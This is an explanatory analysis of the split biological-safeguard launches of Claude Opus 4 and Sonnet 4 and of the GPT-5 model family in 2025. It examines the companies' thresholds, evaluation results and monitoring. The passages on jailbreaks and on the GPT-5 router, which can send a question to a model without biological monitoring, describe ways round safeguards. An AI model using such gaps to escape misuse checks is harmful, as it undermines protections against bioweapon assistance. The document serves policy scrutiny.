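# Different biological safeguard levels for models released together: Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025

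## What was released in 2025, and what do the safeguard levels mean?

In 2025, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each released a family of language models that did not all have the same safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. It put Opus 4, the more capable of the two, under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, and kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5, a group of models under one name, on 7 August. It announced that it would treat the group's main reasoning model, which works through hard problems at length before answering, as highly capable in biology, but made no such announcement about the fast model that answers most questions.

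Sibling models are models that one developer releases together and that differ in size, speed or reasoning effort. A launch that puts siblings under different safeguard levels can be called a split launch. In a split launch, the siblings with extra biological safeguards are the heavier tier, and the rest are the lighter tier.

### Why safeguards follow capability tests, and why biology came first

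Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get a model to disregard its constraints. A developer can add further layers, such as a classifier safeguard, which is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and blocks a narrow class of dangerous biological content. When Anthropic announced its stricter measures, it acknowledged that they add computing costs and may sometimes block legitimate queries.

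Both companies therefore make the safeguards depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, calls this approach "proportional", with the strictest measures for models that pose greater risk and fewer restrictions on the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rests on the same idea. It says that OpenAI's models up to April 2025 had been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks. The difficulty is measuring how capable a model is, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that this takes longer as a model gets closer to a dangerous level of capability.

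Biology reached that line first, and by Anthropic's count, every safety framework that a leading developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for this focus. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. The material obstacles have also been shrinking, since DNA synthesis has become cheaper, reagents come in standard kits and basic laboratory equipment is easy to get. Knowledge and know-how therefore make up a larger share of the obstacles an amateur faces, and a language model can supply some of both. Unlike a web page, it can also answer follow-up questions when a step goes wrong.

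The evidence that models give this kind of help was fairly thin in 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged this. An experiment in 2023 had found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. A laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 also found no benefit from Claude, though it had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols. The internet-only group in that pilot did surprisingly well, which is a reason for more concern, because it suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many biologists suppose. People with the model did much better only in Anthropic's later trials, which tested written planning and involved no laboratory work. Anthropic classes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and reports that its staff debate how large it is.

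Where the thresholds were set probably mattered as well. The RSP's other formal thresholds in 2025 concerned AI research, and the lower of them required a model to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Helping a novice with a known biological agent looks easier than that. The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk. OpenAI had thresholds for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and found GPT-5 below both.

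OpenAI had said publicly that it expected to reach its own threshold. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published in June, described how the company was adding safeguards as its models improved. BGR reported, citing the same post, that OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, o3, remained below the threshold. But Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach it. GPT-5's reasoning model was one of those successors.

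### Anthropic's policy: ASL-2, ASL-3 and the CBRN-3 threshold

Anthropic first published the RSP in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the Claude 4 launch. The policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers how people can use the model, and a security standard, which covers protection against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the model's numerical parameters, and a thief could use them to run the model without the developer's safeguards.

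ASL-2 is the ordinary level, which applied to every Anthropic model before Opus 4. Its deployment standard includes refusal training, automated misuse detection, an enforced usage policy and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Its security standard requires defences that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 has stricter standards for both deployment and security. The deployed model must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous capability in question, and the weights must be well protected against attackers such as criminal hacker groups and terrorist organisations. ASL-3 does not require protection against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

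For biology, a model moves from ASL-2 to ASL-3 when it reaches the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic STEM background to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The policy's summary table covers helping people create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon, while the detailed appendix uses *or*, which is broader because help with a single stage could then be enough.

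The next threshold up, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected that one to require ASL-4.

To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic's policy requires the company to make a positive case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule mattered a great deal in May 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic accepts that there may be a long period when a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. Doubt therefore leads to ASL-3, even when no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

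The decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to ensure that the company follows the policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), an internal group called the Frontier Red Team tested the Claude 4 models and wrote a report, a second internal team reviewed and criticised it, and the two officers then decided. Before going ahead with a decision to deploy, the policy requires them to share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but they do not need the consent of either.

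The definitions above are those of the 2025 launches and may no longer be current, because Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

### OpenAI's policy: the High threshold

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, and must be in place during development for a model with Critical capability.

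In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the person could have done without the model, and OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The Critical level includes models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent.

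OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold are similar. Both concern how much a model helps people with modest training, compared with older tools. Their baseline years differ (2021 for High and 2023 for CBRN-3), and High leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies differ more in how they handle uncertainty. Anthropic's policy has a default for uncertain cases, while OpenAI's framework leaves more to the people judging them. OpenAI uses test scores as warning signs, but decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

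At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gives an outside body a veto over a launch.

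### How the tests work

Anthropic uses two kinds of tests. Rule-out tests are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model fails tasks that a dangerous model would have to manage, the developer can be fairly confident that it is not dangerous at that level. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. They require consistent success on harder, more realistic tasks, usually in trials with human participants, so they are slower and more expensive. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. For Claude 4, the company aimed to rule out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

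Uplift is how much better a person does on a harmful task with a model's help than with ordinary tools alone. Anthropic measured it by giving two groups up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude. Graders scored the plans. An uplift of 2× would mean that the group with Claude averaged twice the other group's score.

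A model that refuses every question about pathogens would show no uplift in tests, whatever its underlying capabilities. Testers therefore try to use a helpful-only model, which is a version with its refusal training removed. The RSP calls for such tests on the assumption that attackers may jailbreak a model or steal its weights. OpenAI also tests versions that almost never refuse, and treats the scores as a lower bound on what a determined user could extract.

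### The two launches

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) presents Opus 4 as the model for long and complex work and Sonnet 4 as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Both can answer quickly or switch to an extended thinking mode. Sonnet 4 was at ASL-2 in either mode, so the safeguard level did not depend on reasoning effort.

GPT-5 has more parts than Claude 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router in ChatGPT sends each message to either the fast model, gpt-5-main, or the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, depending partly on how complex the message is and whether the user has asked for hard thinking. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over. Developers can use OpenAI's API to call the thinking model directly, along with its mini version and a still smaller "nano" version. The "pro" version is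 gpt-5-thinking run with extra computation in parallel.

| Launch | Model | Predecessor | Stated level | Extra biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | not stated | ASL-3, as a precaution | yes |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-2 | no |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | treated as High, as a precaution | yes |
| | gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | treated as High, as a precaution | yes |
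| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | not stated | yes |
| | gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | not stated | not stated |
| | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | not stated | not stated |
| | gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | not stated | not stated |

Anthropic published a finding for each of its two models, including that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3. OpenAI published a biological level only for gpt-5-thinking and its pro setting. It extended the safeguards to the mini version without giving it a level, and it gave no level for the other three models and no reason for leaving them out. A reader can infer that OpenAI considered gpt-5-main below High, but OpenAI did not state this in the system card.

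### Two precautionary designations

Neither company said that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the ASL-3 release of Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not determined that the model passed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out, and it reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also described a risk that the company could not exclude. He said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that someone might try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "that this might be possible".

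After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, Anthropic decided that its next most advanced model would get the ASL-3 protections, whether or not the company had shown by then that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start learning from their faults. That model was Opus 4, and its test results later supported using ASL-3.

OpenAI similarly said it had no "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but described the model as "on the cusp" of being able to. It had used nearly the same sentence about ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. OpenAI gave organisational readiness as its main reason for the High designation, because later updates to gpt-5-thinking might be more capable, whereas Anthropic's reason was that it could not rule the risk out.

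In each launch, the developer applied stronger safeguards to a model that might have been dangerous and released it alongside models that it either judged less capable or did not publicly classify. This approach can let a developer keep its launch date and full product range while limiting the most burdensome safeguards to one tier, but a person who is refused by the more protected model can try a less protected one. Did developers get those benefits in 2025, and did the less protected models make the stronger safeguards less effective?

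## How did Anthropic decide that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 did not?

Anthropic had already chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4, whether or not the model proved to need it, so the biological tests mattered more for Sonnet 4. The RSP would have required ASL-3 for both models unless Anthropic could show that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold.

To qualify for ASL-2 under the policy, a model must also be one that Anthropic judges unlikely to reach the threshold even after outsiders make it more capable with post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning. Anthropic may disregard only surprising advances in those techniques. A model just under the threshold at release would therefore probably not qualify.

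### From snapshots to a decision

Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 using snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each model, it tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidates. It generally ran every evaluation on each snapshot, with extended thinking on and off where possible. Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests, and others did better on cybersecurity or autonomous work.

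To be conservative, Anthropic put every snapshot's scores into one capability report, so a high score by an intermediate snapshot would count even if the final model did worse. The public system card mostly gives results for the final models, with two important exceptions. Participants in the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, and for one of the virology tasks Anthropic published the best score from any snapshot.

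The Frontier Red Team wrote this capability report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote the internal critique of it. Anthropic continued to receive evidence from automated tests, human trials and outside testers, and discussed the final results with external experts. The Frontier Red Team then issued a final version of its report, and the stress-testing team commented on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safeguard level for each model, considering both how capabilities had changed during training and how the release candidates performed.

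The system card leaves out the stress-testing team's critique, and Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results that it considers sensitive, but it shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models. In practice, the public case for treating the two models differently is about biology, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and drew on risk analysis by British and American government institutes. It worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological risks and does not publish those results.

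### The biological results

Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations. It used seven to judge whether a model needed ASL-3 and three to judge whether it needed ASL-4. The ASL-4 evaluations covered creative biology, short computational tasks and a separate round of expert red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model as an attacker would. The table uses Anthropic's verbal description where the system card's text gives no number.

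| Test | Anthropic's benchmark for concern | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: average score (controls 25% ± 13%) | see uplift | not stated | 42% ± 11% | 63% ± 13% |
| Planning trial: uplift | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
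| Long virology task 2 | below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Expert red-teaming | experts' judgement | similar to Sonnet 4 | some improvement, not enough to increase harm | substantially more risk in parts of the process |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | expert level on 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology image test | expert average of 22.1% | above experts | above experts, below Sonnet 3.7 | above experts, slightly above Sonnet 3.7 |
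| LAB-Bench, four parts | human level on all four | below Sonnet 4 on three | nearing human level | human level or better on three |
| DNA synthesis screening test | full success for at least one pathogen | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Creative biology (ASL-4) | no clear threshold | 0.41 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.45 ± 0.08 |
| Short computational tasks (ASL-4) | separate limits for each task | clearly below on 4 of 6 | clearly below on 4 of 6 | clearly below on 4 of 6 |
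| Expert red-teaming (ASL-4) | expert's judgement | far from threshold | not stated | similar to Sonnet 3.7 |

### The planning trial

The planning trial was the only one of these tests that measured uplift directly. Such trials were rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared seven AI companies, and its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

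Anthropic hired outside participants, in groups of eight to ten, to draft the weapon acquisition plans with or without Claude. Those with Claude used a version without safeguards and could turn on extended thinking and Claude's research tool, but received no advice on how to use them. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. After updating its rubric, Deloitte also regraded the earlier Sonnet 3.7 trial, and the uplift came to 1.53×.

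Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its own threat analysis, so by that threshold alone Opus 4 would not have needed ASL-3 either. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. Jared Kaplan told TIME the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". This fits the RSP, but it means that Anthropic's working cutoff was somewhere between Sonnet 4's 1.70× and Opus 4's 2.53×, and the company did not publish where.

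The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have been an uplift of exactly 2.8×. In a control group of eight, one participant scoring 20 points lower would have been enough to produce that change. For Sonnet 4's 42% to reach 2.8×, the controls would have had to average 15%, a combined drop of 80 points across the same eight people.

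The likelihood of a drop that size depends on what the "± 13%" beside the control score means, which Anthropic does not explain when it reports the trial. If it is the standard deviation among participants, the standard error of the group's average is between 4 and 5 points. A shift of 2.5 points could easily happen by chance, while a shift of 10 points would be unlikely. If it is a 95% confidence interval, the interval runs from 12% to 38% and includes the 15% control score at which Sonnet 4 would reach 2.8×. On either reading, Opus 4 could easily have landed on the other side of 2.8×. Sonnet 4 was further from that threshold, though how much further is uncertain with groups this small.

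The upper threshold has a different problem, which Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Unless the scale goes above 100%, which Anthropic did not specify, no group could have reached the level that the company associates with significant added risk, because a perfect score would be only 4× the control score. Anthropic also expresses the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg suggest that this may mean the improvement divided by the assisted group's score, which would make it the same condition, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. This flaw affects only the trial's ability to show that a model is dangerous, not Sonnet 4's clearance, which depended on the lower threshold.

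Ho and Berg also could not tell where the 2.8× and 5× thresholds came from, or what the rubric rewarded. Anthropic argues that the thresholds are cautious because it applied a similar threshold to written plans and real attempts, even though a real attempt is a much stronger test that also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory and found that models from that period did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures.

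Still, people who used Sonnet 4 in the trial scored 17 points more than the controls. In September 2025, when Anthropic publicly explained why it takes biological risk seriously, it said that people using "Claude 4 models—especially Claude Opus 4" wrote better plans, with substantially fewer critical failures, than the controls. Anthropic therefore used the same trial as evidence both that language models could help an attacker and that Sonnet 4 did not help enough to need ASL-3.

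### The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4

Anthropic disclosed that the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released model, so the 1.70× figure is probably too low for the model that customers received. This fits poorly with the company's practice of counting the scores of every snapshot, which can only protect against a weak final version if Anthropic also tests the stronger versions.

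Anthropic replied that it planned further analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision. The system card's changelog lists revisions in July and September 2025, but neither concerns the trial.

The reply is plausible. With controls at 25%, a group using the final Sonnet 4 would have needed to average 70% to reach the published threshold of 2.8×. That is 28 points more than the group using the earlier snapshot scored, and 7 points more than the group using Opus 4, the larger model.

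However, Opus 4 did not cross that line either, and Anthropic still put it under ASL-3. Sonnet 4's result should therefore be compared with the level Anthropic considered too close to the line, which is unpublished but lies between 1.70× and 2.53×. If the final Sonnet 4 had brought its group to 52%, for example, the uplift would have been about 2.1×, and the system card does not indicate how Anthropic would have treated that result. Anthropic's expectation about the final model was a forecast based on other tests, while the policy called for a positive case, so Anthropic had to rely more on those other tests.

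### The virology tasks and the middle zone

In the two long virology tasks, a model acted as an agent, using software tools to work through a series of steps related to acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic developed the tasks with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science. Each task involved designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols, and a model succeeded only if it got every subtask right.

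Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as ruling out ASL-3 capability and a score above 0.8 as ruling it in. Anything between them required additional evaluation. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in threshold, and 0.72 on the second, between the two thresholds. Sonnet 4 scored between the thresholds on both tasks, just above the lower one on the first and nearly halfway between them on the second.

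Anthropic correctly concluded that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but to keep the model at ASL-2, the company needed to rule the capability out, which required a score below 0.5 on these virology tasks. Sonnet 4 scored at least 0.5 on both, so the results were inconclusive under Anthropic's own rules, and the company had to rely on other tests.

The scores arguably make Sonnet 4 look more dangerous than it was. For both tasks, Anthropic counted the best result from five attempts. On the second task it also reported the highest performance of any snapshot, and for part of that task it used a helpful-only model derived from Sonnet 4 because the main model had refused. A novice with five answers might not know which one was right. Anthropic makes this point about its creative biology test, where taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raises Sonnet 4's score from 0.37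 to 0.74 and Opus 4's from 0.45 to 0.81. It considers the lower averages more faithful because an attacker could not check the answers. Applying the same reasoning to the virology tasks would lower both models' scores.

This reasoning is limited, though, because Anthropic chose both the zones and the scoring method, and presumably meant them to fit together. If scoring the best of five attempts is too generous for a model in the middle zone, it is also too generous for Opus 4's score of 0.83, which Anthropic says increased its level of concern.

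The system card says Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", while Anthropic's report on the new protections says, in a nearly identical sentence, that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The RSP calls for the second, stronger wording. That wording fits the planning trial, in which the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 reached 1.70× against a limit of 2.8×, but it fits the virology tasks poorly, because Sonnet 4 had already passed the level below which Anthropic could rule out concern.

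### What the experts judged

For the ASL-3 red-teaming, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with Claude, testing standard and helpful-only versions. Anthropic asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, which is very close to the question the company had to answer. It set no numerical threshold.

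The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm, and it performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors", though not necessarily all, from succeeding. Several of Anthropic's outside red-teaming partners also reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

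The red-teaming was probably the best evidence for clearing Sonnet 4, since the virology tasks were inconclusive and the older snapshot weakened the planning trial. It produced a direct answer and compared the model with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. However, the system card includes only Anthropic's short summary of the findings, not the experts' detailed report, so outsiders cannot see which improvements the experts noticed in Sonnet 4 or why they considered them harmless.

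The red-teaming was also not fully independent of the other tests. Deloitte supplied the red-teamers, graded the planning trial, wrote the bioweapons knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. Its judgements could still be right, and using the same specialists probably made them more consistent. But some of the agreement between test results that Opus 4 was more dangerous may reflect one firm's view of what matters in building a biological weapon.

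### Tests that barely separated the siblings

Each Claude 4 model did better than experts on 17 of the 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, compared with 18 for both Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic set its threshold at 27, and it warns that the scores are unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. The threshold is also rather high for its purpose. Anthropic treats the model as a stand-in for a novice who has its help. A novice who could outdo specialists with doctorates on half the questions would already have gained a great deal, so a score of 17 is weak evidence that either model was safe.

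The virology image test is harder to reconcile with the decision to treat the two models differently. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions that combine text and images. Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1%, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7 all beat it. By this threshold alone, Anthropic could not have ruled out the need for ASL-3 for any of the three. The company instead called the test saturated, meaning no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average.

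Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The highest score they knew of on the test was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and the questions had been extensively reviewed, so they saw no reason to think models had reached the test's ceiling. They also considered it much more informative about biological risk than the other public tests companies commonly used, because its questions draw on the practical knowledge virologists need when an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic may have been right that the human baseline no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, but in that case it needed a new threshold for the test, and it did not offer one.

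LAB-Bench, a public benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse, showed a moderate difference between the two models. Opus 4 reached or exceeded human performance on protocol questions, DNA sequence questions and molecular cloning, but scored well below it on interpreting figures. Sonnet 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 in the same three areas and was close to the human level. Anthropic's threshold required human-level performance in all four areas, so Opus 4 did not meet it because of its poor result on figures. No model completed the whole DNA synthesis screening test, which is about the checks that gene synthesis companies run on orders.

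The ASL-4 tests showed little difference between the models. On creative biology, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored within the margin of error of Sonnet 3.7. A biosecurity expert who spent two days with helpful-only models found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping specialists develop new threats. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of the six short computational tasks. Results on the other two were less clear, and Anthropic found that models could do well on some of the tasks by looking up or recalling published answers.

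### Was the gap real?

The results were mixed because the gap between the models depended on the kind of test. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored about the same on tests that mostly measured knowledge. They differed most on long tasks with many steps, such as the virology workflows and a two-day planning exercise. One would expect this difference, since Anthropic sold Opus 4 for long and complex work.

This difference should also matter for the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic says its biosecurity advisers expected most of the danger to come from help with long processes that require repeated interactions. Single facts matter less, and the ASL-3 measures do not try to block all of them. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that can carry a project further would be more useful to a novice attacker.

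The planning trial supports the same conclusion despite its small groups. The Opus 4 group scored 21 points more than the Sonnet 4 group. If Anthropic's margins are standard deviations or 95% confidence intervals, that difference is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone would be a poor explanation. The older snapshot may explain some of the gap, but not the virology results, where Opus 4 also led. Opus 4 was not better at everything, which suggests that its lead in biology was not just a by-product of being the larger model. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Sonnet 4 consistently beat it at building software to improve a weaker model's performance.

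### How far was Sonnet 4 from the threshold?

Much of Anthropic's published argument for clearing Sonnet 4 compares it with other models. Sonnet 4 gave less uplift than Opus 4, scored lower on the virology tasks and seemed to red-teamers much like Sonnet 3.7. The gap with Opus 4 does not show how far Sonnet 4 is from being dangerous. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is more useful, because Anthropic had judged that model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. But it depends on that earlier judgement being right, and repeated use of it could let each model be slightly more capable than the last without any of them triggering a change. Anthropic recognises this danger in its creative biology test, where it does not treat similarity to earlier models as strong evidence because gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold.

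In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, objected more broadly that the companies' evaluation reports did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. In a follow-up that August, he wrote that a developer can show that an AI system is safe by showing either that it has no dangerous capabilities or that it would be safe even if it had them. Anthropic no longer claimed that Opus 4 lacked the capability and relied on safeguards instead. For Sonnet 4, it still relied on showing that the capability was absent, which Stein-Perlman thought was the weakest part of the companies' reports.

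Ho and Berg were more sympathetic. They credited Anthropic with describing more biological evaluations, in more detail, than the other companies they examined. OpenAI, for example, had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. They concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Public benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult, private tests are reported in too little detail to interpret, and neither kind properly covers hands-on skill or access to a suitable laboratory. But the tests did make the danger plausible, so Ho and Berg considered Anthropic "largely justified" in using ASL-3 for Opus 4.

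Ho and Berg did not assess the decision on Sonnet 4, but their reasoning makes it harder to defend. If the tests are too uninformative to rule out the risk from Opus 4, they can rule it out for Sonnet 4 only if its results were clearly more reassuring, and its results on the virology tasks did not meet Anthropic's own threshold for ruling the risk out. Ho and Berg also say that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability creates extra work and friction. They would put more trust in third-party evaluations. In May 2025 the incentive was stronger for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because Anthropic had already accepted the burden of ASL-3 for Opus 4 and would have had to extend it to a second model.

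The red-teamers' judgement and the low uplift in the planning trial both suggest that Sonnet 4 had not crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. But the RSP required Anthropic to show that the model was well below the threshold, and the published scores do not show this without the experts' judgement. Anthropic has continued to rely on such judgements. In September 2026, the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of Anthropic's case for a later model, on the separate question of novel weapons, depended on what people observed in red-teaming. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the Claude 4 launch, notes that the RSP lets the company apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 and could have done so for Sonnet 4.

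## Where did OpenAI draw the line inside GPT-5?

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a single product but put the extra biological safeguards on only some of the models inside it. In ChatGPT, the router usually chose the model, and therefore the safeguards that applied to a user's question. Anthropic, by contrast, offered Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under separate names, so anyone who chose one could look up its safeguard level.

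### One biology question, two routes

Suppose a graduate student asks ChatGPT why the virus she is growing in cell culture keeps dying out. A router chooses the model based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needs tools, and whether she asks for hard thinking. It sends the question to gpt-5-main if it looks simple and to gpt-5-thinking if it looks hard.

On the gpt-5-thinking route, automated monitors check the student's message, any calls the model makes to outside tools, and the final answer, which they can block. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse and may ban the account. Using a taxonomy of biological threats, it trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends. OpenAI describes these measures only for gpt-5-thinking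 and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

If the question goes to gpt-5-main instead, the student still gets a model with some safety training. OpenAI trained every GPT-5 model to give "safe-completions", which are answers that help as much as the company's safety policy allows. The model can explain the general science behind a borderline question and leave out the laboratory detail. But OpenAI does not describe any monitoring of gpt-5-main's answers for biological content.

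The router chooses a model for each message, so one conversation can move between the two models. Once the student reaches her usage limit, she gets either gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has the biological safeguards, or gpt-5-main-mini, for which OpenAI describes none. Developers who use the API skip the router and call a reasoning model by name. The full and mini versions have the safeguards in the API too, but OpenAI does not mention any for the nano version.

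Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it designed the router as a biological safeguard. It trains the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct. None of these signals measures how dangerous a question is. Complex questions are probably somewhat more likely to be dangerous, and a long request to fix a failing protocol is more likely to reach gpt-5-thinking than a request for a definition. The heavier safeguards therefore probably covered a larger share of dangerous questions than of all questions. But short questions can be dangerous too, and these signals don't specifically train the router to send those to gpt-5-thinking.

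But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to use weaker models. In *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz expected the company to favour models that use less computing power, and so to send many questions to a weaker model than the user wanted. He added that a user who got a poor answer would not know whether the router had picked the wrong model. Similarly, the student could not easily tell whether a monitor had checked her question, and a researcher testing ChatGPT's biological safeguards through the router would have had the same trouble interpreting the results.

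OpenAI could have made the router send every biology question to gpt-5-thinking, but it did not describe such a rule when it launched GPT-5. Mowshowitz suggested a similar rule for messages about self-harm, where the reasoning model had done very well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) later mentioned "routing to specific safer models" as a possible response to sensitive conversations.

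### Three descriptions of what was High

OpenAI describes which models it treated as High differently across the GPT-5 system card. It treats gpt-5-thinking as High in the introduction, and its short web summary of the card repeats only that version. It treats "this launch" as High in the section on biological tests, which taken literally would include gpt-5-main and all the small models. In the section on safeguards, OpenAI says the system-level protections cover all traffic to two models, gpt-5-thinking (including the pro setting) and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

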